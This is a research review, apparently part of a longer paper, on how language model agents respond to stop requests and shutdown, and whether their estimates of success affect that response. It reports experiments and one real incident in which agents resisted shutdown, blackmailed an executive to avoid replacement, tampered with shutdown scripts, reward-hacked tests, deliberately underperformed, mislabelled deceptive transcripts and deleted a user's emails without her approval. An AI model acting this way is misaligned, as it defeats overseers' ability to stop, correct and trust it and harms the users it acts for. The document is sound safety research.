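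Success was easier to predict later in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted it in an older set of coding runs from behavioural features such as error messages and repeated actions, and the score within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For the two models whose activations they studied, behavioural features reached 0.656, but only over complete runs. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Large readable swings in value estimates may therefore be more common late in a run and in less capable agents, though these results come from outside predictions of success, not the agents' own estimates.

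### Whether models act on what they register

*Claim Laundering* (2026) found that models' activations can contain evidence that an action failed which their judgements do not use. It tested models that judge whether an agent's last action took effect, including cases where the written record claimed success regardless of what had happened. On phone tasks, the open models' judgements scored only 0.51 to 0.61 in those cases. Across all phone cases, probes on the same models' activations scored 0.77 to 0.80, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59.

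Silva and colleagues suggest using steering to test whether coding agents use the information that probes find. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations and observing what changes.

Models' stated estimates provide some evidence that they use such estimates in decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to solve coding tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is 2p − 1 from accepting and 0 from declining, so a model that maximises expected profit should accept when p is above 0.5. This rule is the value-gap inequality with no penalty for continuing.

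The models' estimates were too high, but their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. Several models became much more selective after failures even though their estimates fell only a little, which indicates risk aversion. This counts against the idea that a low estimate leads language models to gamble, at least when little is at stake.

The experiment tests the link between an estimate and a decision to begin a task, not a decision to stop one. Declining a contract also doesn't involve disobeying anyone. The models gave their estimate and decision together, so stating a number may have influenced the choice.

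In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call during software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more confident on average as they worked, and their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend in other models, so whether stated confidence rises or falls during a task depends on the model, the prompt or both.

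### Desperation when a task is failing

Steering experiments can show whether an internal state affects behaviour, and Anthropic has run some on a state that appears when tasks go badly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in neutral text. This gave them an emotion vector for each word, which is a direction in the model's activations. They stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

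The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. For example, when a user says they took a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, though the rest of the message stays the same.

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when Claude considered cheating. It subsided after Claude passed the tests with a shortcut that worked only on those test cases. The vector also became active in a long coding session when Claude noted that it was using up its token budget.

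Anthropic then steered the model on similar coding tasks whose requirements no legitimate solution could meet. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking (passing the tests without doing the task), while adding the "calm" vector reduced it. With the "desperate" vector added, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading the transcript might not notice the vector's influence.

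In the other steering experiment, Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves this way.

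Without steering, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Other emotions had more complicated effects. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

### From desperation to interruption

Desperation is different from a low value estimate, so these results don't show that a low value estimate makes a model resist being stopped. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing a trivial task, for example, has little reason for desperation. The desperation vector may respond to high stakes or a lack of time as much as to a low chance of success, and a shrinking token budget changes several of these at once. To separate them, an experimenter could continue the run many times from the same point and compare the model's success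 rate with the vector's activation at that point.

Steering also differs from natural fluctuation because the experimenter chooses how strongly to add the vector, and may push the model into states it seldom reaches on its own. When Anthropic subtracted the "calm" vector, the model produced outbursts such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH." The experiments show that adding enough of the "desperation" vector increases blackmail, but not how much of the original 22% blackmail rate was due to that vector being naturally high.

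The blackmail was preventive resistance rather than a refusal to stop, because the model acted to prevent its replacement and nobody had told Alex to halt. The threat of replacement also created the desperate situation, whereas an agent whose task is failing may become desperate before anyone tries to interrupt it. Reward hacking is not resistance. An agent that cared only about passing tests might cheat because cheating offered the best chance of reward.

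Even so, the results challenge the simplest prediction about low value estimates, that an agent that sees almost no chance of success becomes indifferent to being stopped. Repeated failure raised the "desperate" vector, and artificially raising that vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. If the natural rise has the same effect, a failing task could make an agent more likely to act in advance to prevent being stopped. The agent might treat replacement as worse than failure, or it might break rules more readily under pressure, regardless of what it expects to gain.

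The effect would also have to last until the model dealt with the threat of interruption, but emotion vectors change quickly with the text. The "desperate" vector became active when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. The vector can therefore rise or fall when the text changes subject, even if the agent's prospects stay the same. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that stored the assistant's emotional state, but they note that the model can draw on its representations of earlier tokens. Activity in the "desperate" vector during a failed test might therefore fade before a stop request arrives and still affect the response.

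## Experiments that stop language model agents partway through a task

The steering experiments on desperation never told the model to stop. Other researchers have sent stop requests to language model agents partway through a task, and one large experiment also varied the timing of the request. None of the experiments in this section measured the agent's value estimate when the request arrived, so they test only how agents respond to stop requests, not whether volatile value estimates affect that response.

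### How ShutdownMod works

ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues' method, starts from a recording of an agent at work. A control program cuts the recording at a chosen point, inserts a stop request there, and shows the model under test everything up to that point, as though the model were in the middle of the task. The model can then stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or check that the request is authentic. If it issues a task command instead, the program records the command but doesn't run it.

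The check exists because agents read a lot of text from unknown sources, and a sensible agent should not obey a shutdown instruction it finds in a data file. Each genuine request carries a digital signature, and the agent's instructions identify the operator whose signature it can trust. An agent that asks for a check receives a verdict and can then reply once more. Checking is optional, and an agent that stops without checking has complied.

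Biyani and colleagues tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B. They took 50 tasks from each of three datasets. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of hard tasks done by typing commands, and SWE-chat of recordings of developers working with a coding agent.

For each model and task, the experiment tested six stop requests at ten injection positions, for a total of 63,000 planned trials. An injection position is the point in the recording where the request goes in, expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. The requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancellation of the task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. All six told the agent to stop immediately.

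### How often agents carried on

The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Most of it came from Qwen and DeepSeek. Qwen's rate was 11.7% on Terminal-Bench and 6.1% on SWE-chat, and DeepSeek's was 8.5% on Terminal-Bench and 3.6% on SWE-bench. Kimi reached 3.9% on Terminal-Bench. The other four models stayed at or below 1.1% on every dataset.

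These rates exclude replies in which the agent neither stopped nor clearly carried on, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Such replies were more common than non-compliance on all three datasets, at 2.4%, 6.0% and 1.9%. For DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench, they made up 20% of the total.

The non-compliance rates also include some replies that look like clumsy use of the controls. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant replies with a labelled reason accepted the order to stop but used the command for postponing it. For the plain order to stop, which had the highest non-compliance rate on that dataset, the share was 46%.

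In other replies, agents had less excuse for not stopping, because they had confirmed that the request was authentic. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". If unsubmitted work counts for nothing, an agent in that position has a large value gap, since continuing almost guarantees success and stopping forfeits it. The reply fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Kimi compared the value of continuing with the value of stopping.

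One of the six requests, the cancellation, should shrink the value gap. It tells the agent that nobody will merge its changes, so finishing the task should be worth little more than stopping. The cancellation had the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three datasets, at 0.46%, 1.10% and 0.29%. However, the requests also differ in wording, urgency and stated source. On SWE-bench, the rate for the plain order to stop was almost as low, at 0.57%, and when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, agents disobeyed the overseer's halt less often than the cancellation.

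### Results by injection position

The table shows non-compliance at five of the ten positions on the two benchmarks, for all models together and for the two models that resisted most.

| Injection position | SWE-bench, all models | SWE-bench, DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench, all models | Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | Terminal-Bench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 0.33% | 1.64% | 3.97% | 0.98% | 21.55% |
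| 0.2–0.3 | 0.37% | 2.21% | 4.10% | 6.11% | 14.83% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.80% | 4.64% | 4.52% | 10.69% | 11.54% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 1.04% | 4.50% | 3.34% | 12.00% | 5.88% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1.21% | 6.10% | 1.87% | 8.68% | 2.89% |

On SWE-bench, agents were more likely to carry on when the request came later. The rise was uneven, and the rate in the fifth tenth, 1.24%, was slightly higher than in the last. The rise also rests on few replies, with about 7 non-compliant replies in the first tenth and 25 in the last, out of roughly 2,100 each time. DeepSeek's count rose from 5 to 18, which accounts for 13 of the 18 extra replies.

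On Terminal-Bench, the overall rate of disobedience peaks just past the middle of the task and then falls by more than half. This curve mostly reflects opposite trends in two models. Qwen disobeyed less as the task went on, while DeepSeek's rate rose from 1% to 12% before dropping slightly at the end.

On SWE-chat, where positions ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%, but the models again differed. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.1% in the earliest fifth of these positions to 3.0% in the latest, and Kimi's rose from 1.1% to 2.8%, while Qwen's fell from 6.3% to 4.4%.

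### The reasons agents gave

A separate model labelled the reason each non-compliant reply gave for continuing. These labels explain much of the fall in Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench. In the first tenth of the task, 2.84% of all replies on that benchmark dismissed the request as suspicious, compared with 0.30% in the last tenth, and most replies of this kind came from Qwen. Without these replies, non-compliance across all models was 1.1% in the first tenth, 3.5% just past the middle and 1.6% in the last tenth. The fall in Qwen's rate therefore seems to reflect its trust in the message more than its estimate of its chances of success.

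On SWE-bench, some of the late rise came from agents that said they were nearly finished. No agent gave this reason in the first four tenths of the task, but it appeared in 0.40% of all replies (about eight) in the ninth tenth and 0.24% (about five) in the last. This fits the idea that agents resist more when success is close. However, more of the rise came from replies that gave no reason, which went from 0.05% in the first tenth to 0.77% in the last.

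Terminal-Bench shows a different pattern, with "nearly finished" peaking at 0.73% just past the middle of the recording and falling to 0.05% in the last tenth. Many agents may already have completed the task by then, which would leave them little to lose by stopping. Other experiments test this possibility directly.

The reasons an agent gives may also not be its real ones. A model that has started to issue its next command can produce a plausible excuse afterwards, and "I'm almost done" is a common excuse in the human writing that models learn from. Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels do not establish an agent's motivation.

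### Stop requests that agents read as deadlines

On SWE-bench, agents failed to comply with the token-budget warning more often than with any other request, in 1.46% of cases. About 14% of these non-compliant replies treated the warning as a deadline. Kimi, for example, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". No other request on SWE-bench had this effect. Another 24% of the non-compliant replies to the warning said the work was nearly finished.

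The effect was much larger when agents could not check signatures. They disobeyed the budget warning in 20.6% of SWE-bench trials and 31.1% of Terminal-Bench trials, but disobeyed the overseer's halt in 0.9% and 3.1%. On SWE-bench, Kimi carried on in 46% of trials, DeepSeek in 40% and Gemini in 38%. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 carried on in 70%.

A simple value calculation predicts the opposite, because an agent about to run out of tokens is less likely to finish, so its value gap should shrink and it should be more willing to stop. One possible explanation is that these agents did not see themselves as disobeying anyone. If the message means "you have a little time left", working faster is a reasonable response. Another is that scarcity itself makes a model keep working. Anthropic's "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed it was using up its token budget, though nobody has measured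 that vector in ShutdownMod.

The two explanations call for different tests. If agents misread the warning, a clearer message should make them stop, regardless of their prospects. If a low budget makes them press on, they should also resist a plain order to stop that arrives shortly after they learn the budget is low.

### What changes without the signature check

Biyani and colleagues first ran the experiment without a signature check. They sent each request as plain text, at one position per task and request, which gave about 300 replies per model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's reported non-compliance rate was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it. The rates were 29.1% and 3.9% for Kimi, and 23.0% and zero for Fable 5.

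Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Without the check, a reply that neither stopped nor gave a decision counted as non-compliant, but in the main experiment many such replies did not. Comparing how often each model failed to stop for any reason puts both sets of runs on the same footing:

| Model on Terminal-Bench | Did not stop, with the check | Did not stop, without the check |
|---|---|---|
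| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

The check still seems to help three of these models a lot, but DeepSeek stopped far more reliably without it, perhaps because the extra options gave it more ways to answer badly.

With the check, Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.55% in the first tenth of the task to 2.89% in the last, but without the check it rose from 35.5% to 60.0%. Each figure without the check comes from only about 30 replies, so the rise is about twice its standard error. Even so, changing how the request arrived seems to have reversed the trend for the same model on the same tasks. If Qwen's value estimate were the main influence on its response, both trends should have gone in the same direction, because its prospects at each position did not depend on the signature.

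Biyani and colleagues also hid the overseer's stop request in files and query results that agents read during their tasks, where obeying it would be a mistake. Gemini, which rarely disobeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. Qwen stopped for none and Fable 5 for one. Any experiment on value estimates therefore needs a stop request whose authority the agent accepts, or it will partly measure the agent's caution about forged messages.

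### Why this does not test value estimates

Biyani and colleagues did not set out to study value estimates, and their position results don't show how those estimates affect resistance. A later position doesn't imply a higher estimate, since stated confidence rises over a coding task in some models and falls in others. DeepSeek's greater resistance at later positions on SWE-bench could therefore come from better prospects, worse prospects, or something unrelated to its prospects.

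The way the stop requests arrived also makes the results harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, the request replaced the output of the agent's latest command. If that command had just run the tests, the agent never saw whether they passed, so the experiment can't show how it would have responded to the result. On Terminal-Bench, the request came after the output, which the agent could read. On SWE-chat, the model took over from a recording that a different model might have made, so any value estimate it had would have come from reading that recording.

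On SWE-chat, late requests also looked less like tests than early ones. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test, and the average score fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones. On the two benchmarks, the scores barely changed with position. If the agents themselves found late requests more realistic, that alone might have changed their behavior, but the judges' scores don't establish what the agents noticed.

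Low rates of non-compliance make small effects hard to detect. Suppose an agent normally disobeys in 0.8% of trials and a jump in its value estimate doubles this to 1.6%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,900 independent trials with the jump and 2,900 without it. ShutdownMod has at most 3,000 trials per model on each dataset, and trials from the same task are not independent. For models that almost always complied, even a large effect on their inclination to resist could go undetected.

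The rise on SWE-bench is also small enough to have many possible causes. In the graded formula with τ at 0.1, the net gap has to increase by only 0.13 to go from 0.33% to 1.21%. An agent's chance of success could easily rise that much over a task, but a slightly weaker aversion to disobeying would have the same effect, as would a longer conversation that made the original instructions less prominent.

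Biyani and colleagues call their position results descriptive, and did not test whether position caused the differences. The effect of volatility is even harder to determine from these results. ShutdownMod puts two agents stopped at position 0.8 in the same group, even if one made steady progress and the other reached the same chance of success after a series of setbacks and recoveries.

### A halt notice from a server

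*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which agents almost never stopped when told to. The agents had to run a routine check of a server's disk use, memory, load and busiest processes, which normally took four commands, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, they received a notice that the operation had been halted and that they should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

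The first two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both well behind today's models. Neither stopped in any of the 40 runs with a halt notice. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, as expected if they finished the job, since three commands remain after the first and two after the second. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was in the conversation, all 20 agents carried on but acknowledged it in their final message. These 20 can't have overlooked the notice, though some may have seen themselves as wrapping up rather than refusing. Munirathinam's measure does not distinguish between the two.

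Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%) when the notice appeared in the command output after the second command, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed all ten runs in which nobody interrupted it, so it was not stopping because it had finished. In a separate simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, but the other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most five of 20.

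This comparison suggests that the models behaved differently because of something other than their estimates of success. The check was easy, and all the models completed it when not interrupted, so each had good reason to expect success. If the models' estimates were similar, the difference must come from how much they value being stopped, how much they mind disobeying, or how readily they notice the message and treat it as an order.

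The two timings, a quarter and half of the way through the four commands, add little. Munirathinam combined their results. No agent stopped in any of the 20 runs at each timing, which rules out a large effect in which one timing makes most agents stop. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because a true stopping rate of up to about 17% is compatible with seeing no stops in 20 runs. The commands were also harmless and nearly always worked, so an accurate estimate of success would have stayed close to 1 throughout, leaving almost no volatility to study.

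Another part of the same work shows a bigger contrast in timing. As the agent connected, before it had run any commands, the server displayed a notice that automated access was prohibited. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20, although neither stopped once the check was under way. Munirathinam suggests that an agent loses little by withdrawing before it has put work into a task. An agent that maximises expected reward would ignore past effort and respond only to having fewer steps left before success. On a four-step task that is a small change, so a rising value estimate seems unlikely to explain such a large drop in compliance. The two notices also differed in wording, and Gemini showed the reverse pattern, withdrawing in 11 of 20 runs at the start but stopping in 16 of 20 once it was working.

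Agents can also respond badly to a message mid-task because they lack the skill to use it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents 60% of the way through a task to add, correct or withdraw part of the request. They measured how well the agents adapted, not whether the agents would stop. When a user added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions. An agent that struggles to adjust its plan to a new message might also mishandle a stop request, even if it has no attachment to finishing the task.

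### A deployed agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, outside any experiment, an agent kept going after its user told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can act for a person through their computer. Its user, Summer Yue, directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval.

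Willison (2026) describes the screenshots that Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*), where she killed its processes.

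Yue blamed the size of the inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the conversation grew too long for the model to hold, so the software compressed the earlier part, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The lost instruction may explain why the agent started deleting emails, but she ordered it to stop only later, so it can't have continued because that compression removed her orders.

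Those orders may not have reached the model in time. In the release notes for version 2026.2.24, published after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the software abort a run. This suggests the software had previously handled Yue's words as ordinary messages. According to OpenClaw's current help page, *Steering queue*, ordinary messages wait in some settings until the agent finishes its run, but by default the software tries to pass them on immediately. The reports don't establish which setting Yue was using. If her messages were waiting in a queue, the model had not received them and so could not have refused them.

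The agent's later apology doesn't settle the matter. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes the agent as telling Yue that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, and that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. It was referring to her original instruction to wait for approval. A model can also write such an apology after rereading the conversation, even if it didn't have access to the instruction when it acted.

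None of these reports records how the task was going in a way that would indicate the agent's value estimate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* comes closest. It reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to look at this inbox. The agent's comments suggest that it saw more email left to clear, but not how much, or whether the work had been going well or badly. Researchers would need at least a log of when each message reached the model, and the results of the commands before it, to tell a delivery failure from resistance and to connect either to the state of the task.

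## Experiments that change what the agent would lose by stopping

An experimenter who can't read an agent's value estimate can still change how much the agent would lose by stopping. An agent that has handed in its work loses little when it shuts down, while an agent with unsaved work may lose all of it. If the value gap causes resistance, the second agent should resist more. Several experiments have made this kind of change without measuring the gap, so they test only whether resistance changes when the gap probably does.

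### A shutdown in the middle of a mathematics task

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes an experiment by the company's interpretability team. An agent had to run a command called next_task to get each math problem, repeat this until the reply was "Done", and then submit all its answers. On the third call, it received a problem and a notice that the next call would shut it down. Making that call would prevent the agent from submitting any answers.

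The team counted an agent as compliant only if its next action was to call next_task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the rest, it took other actions, such as trying to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script. Not all of these actions are sabotage, and the user's opening message had not yet asked the agent to allow a shutdown.

Gemini's compliance rose to 84% when the opening message warned that a shutdown notice might arrive and told the agent to comply. In the remaining runs, it sometimes only looked around the file system, but it also tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Compliance reached 100% when the message said that allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and stayed there when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt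 to avoid shutdown under these last two messages.

In another version, the team restored the original instructions but sent the shutdown request after the agent had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run (1,000 for Gemini and 500 for each of the others). The theory predicts this, because an agent that has finished its task has nothing left to lose by stopping. The result also fits the possibility that the agents had only been confused, because after submission no instruction conflicted with the request.

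### Unclear instructions or an unfinished task?

The team favoured the second explanation, that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. The threat of being wiped made no difference. Gemini also wondered whether the notice was part of the challenge, in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. In the comments, one of the investigators compared Gemini to an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early.

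A commenter replied that the team had described the reasoning that worries people. On this view, Gemini resisted because it recognised that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. Clear instructions prevailed, in the commenter's view, because current models give more weight to following them than to this reasoning. Another commenter doubted that the warning was ambiguous, arguing that a person taking a quiz who had agreed to give up their pen on request would not try to hide it.

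In reply, an investigator accepted that a model resists because shutdown would prevent the particular task it has been given, but saw no evidence that training has made models preserve themselves whatever they are doing. The first commenter thought this distinction mattered little, since a model that concludes anew in each session that shutdown would defeat its goal is about as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to preserve itself. The investigator expected that developers could state limits in plain language and have models obey them, but the commenter expected such fixes to fail as models reason further ahead.

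If Gemini was only unsure which instruction took precedence, it should resist about as often when it expects to get the problems wrong as when it expects to get them right. If it resisted because shutdown would keep it from completing the task, it should resist less as its expected chance of success falls. In that case, the message about precedence would have worked by making resistance less attractive or by making a shutdown count as success. The experiment can't separate these two readings because the problems were very easy, so Gemini's value estimate was presumably high in every run.

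An effect would be easiest to detect in the version with 84% compliance. Under the graded formula with τ at 0.1, a rise of 0.1 in the value gap would increase non-compliance there from 16% to 34%. In the versions with full compliance, the same rise would probably leave non-compliance below 1%.

Wording alone has large effects in this environment, which Google DeepMind adapted from one by the research group Palisade. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance depended on how clear and strong the instruction was and where it appeared. An experiment that varies an agent's prospects therefore has to keep the instructions identical.

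### When only a forbidden shortcut will finish the job

Another way to change what an agent loses by obeying is to block every permitted route to success. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) wrote seven office-style tasks for command-line agents, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one, the agent must submit its analyses before someone decommissions the virtual machine it is using. It can ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

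Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the job, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the matching baseline. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The value gap can explain why the importance of the task made so little difference. Suppose the approved procedure works 95% of the time and the shortcut always works. If success is worth 1, the shortcut gains the agent 0.05, and tripling the value of success raises that gain to only 0.15. Blocking the approved procedure raises it to 1, even if success is still worth only 1. The researchers stressed the importance of success only where the approved procedure was open, so they didn't test whether importance matters when obeying the rules means failure.

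Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 85%. Most of the jobs are unrelated to stopping the agent. In one, for example, the shortcut is to take computing credits from another team. The result is therefore better evidence about breaking rules to finish a task than about resisting interruption.

### Decisions about the agent itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of losses in *SURVAIVAL*. In their scenarios, a simulated person brings a problem to an agent, and the agent learns through its tools that the right step will get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The person then leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks.

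Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome, for whatever reason. This covers non-compliance, preventive resistance and milder behaviour such as protesting before complying. A language model judged each episode, and fixed rules checked the log of the agent's tool use to see whether it had taken the right step. Both checks were necessary. In 35% of the episodes with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step and never did. In another 13%, it used the expected tool but altered what it submitted, for example by leaving important facts out of a report.

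Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time, and in 70% of those cases they never took the right step. The self-preservation rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the nine types of decision, it was highest for giving up access or computing power (69%) and near the middle for accepting shutdown.

The overall rate is far higher than those in ShutdownMod, but ShutdownMod's agents were ordered to stop, whereas these agents had to make a decision. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61%, and in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay, though they accept that deferring can be reasonable.

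### Changing one pressure at a time

The benchmark has 142 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues wrote twelve by hand, with eight pressures towards self-preservation all set high, and then wrote eight variants of each, lowering one pressure in each variant. A language model generated the other 34, which the researchers reviewed.

With every pressure high, agents blocked the right outcome in 24% of episodes. They showed self-preservation and cited their own fate as the reason in 10% of episodes, and cited the task as the reason in 12%. The table shows the change in each figure in percentage points. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

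| What the variant changes | Outcome blocked | Cites own fate | Cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction, not permanent deletion | −12* | −7* | 0 |
| Others can cover the work without the agent | −8* | 0 | −6* |
| The step happens unless the agent blocks it | −8* | +9* | −3 |
| The person guides the agent through its first checks | −7* | 0 | −6* |
| The person puts those at risk first | −7* | +1 | −6* |
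| The text exaggerates the consequences into a disaster | −6* | −1 | −4* |
| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| An outside reviewer receives the full log | −4 | 0 | −3 |

The variants in the first two rows both shrink the value gap. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it reduces the loss to the agent, while a good fallback reduces the loss to the task. In the original scenarios, the fallback has about a 30% chance of covering the work. If an agent has a 90% chance of doing the work and cares only whether it gets done, the gap is 0.6. If others are certain to cover the work, the gap falls below zero. Each change reduced the kind of self-preservation it should affect and barely changed the other.

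Swings in the value estimate during a task hardly change what an agent would lose if it were permanently shut down. They should therefore affect agents that resist interruption to protect their task much more than agents that resist to avoid deletion.

The effects differed greatly between models, which averages don't show. Replacing deletion with restriction cut outcome-blocking by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to any of the eight changes. Gemini may have been so far above its threshold that no single change brought it close, or its behaviour may not depend on these losses at all.

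The reasons that agents give may also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues had saved reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In 35 of its 79 episodes with self-preservation, the reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of those 35. The reasoning did vary with the agent's fate, mentioning survival in 4% of episodes when the agent faced restriction and in 45% to 67% under every other condition.

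### When someone else bears the cost

Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that keep the decision the same but change who would be harmed. In one pair, a person asks a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. Agents showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes when the memory held nothing important to others, and in 54% when it also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The agent would stop existing in both versions, so the difference comes from what the clinic would lose.

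Zhang and colleagues count keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation, because telling the person about the notes would have been enough. Some of the behaviour behind the 54% figure may still be sensible, since a careful human engineer might also copy the notes before deleting anything. A supervisor who needed the agent gone immediately would still have met resistance, but for a good reason.

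In another pair, an operations agent marks which services must survive a cost cut, and one service does not qualify. Agents protected that service or misreported the rule in 51% of episodes when the service was the agent itself, and in 64% when it was an ordinary tool. None of the agents in the tool version cited their own fate. The 51% rate is therefore not good evidence of a strong wish to survive. The difference between the two rates is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents protect tools more than themselves.

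The other pairs do suggest that an agent's own fate affects its behaviour. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. Agents labelling transcripts to train a deception detector passed off deceptive ones as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

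These experiments compare scenarios whose text fixed what the agent would lose by stopping, so the loss did not change with its progress on a task. The agents may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B described the episode as a probable test in more than 90% of their saved reasoning, yet Kimi K3 still showed self-preservation in 29% of those episodes and Qwen3.8-27B in 48%.

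### Sunk cost and a high estimate

Late in a task, an agent has often done a lot of work and may also be close to success. Either could make it harder to stop. Sunk cost is the tendency to carry on because of effort already spent, even though carrying on can't recover it, whereas a value estimate concerns only what is still to come. Both predict that the agent will resist stopping when a long task is going well, but only sunk cost predicts this when the task is going badly.

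| Coding agent's situation | If the value estimate drives resistance | If sunk cost drives resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 of 50, 90% chance of success | Resists | Complies |
| Step 45, 90% chance of success | Resists | Resists |
| Step 45, 10% chance of success | Complies | Resists |
| Step 5, 10% chance of success | Complies | Complies |

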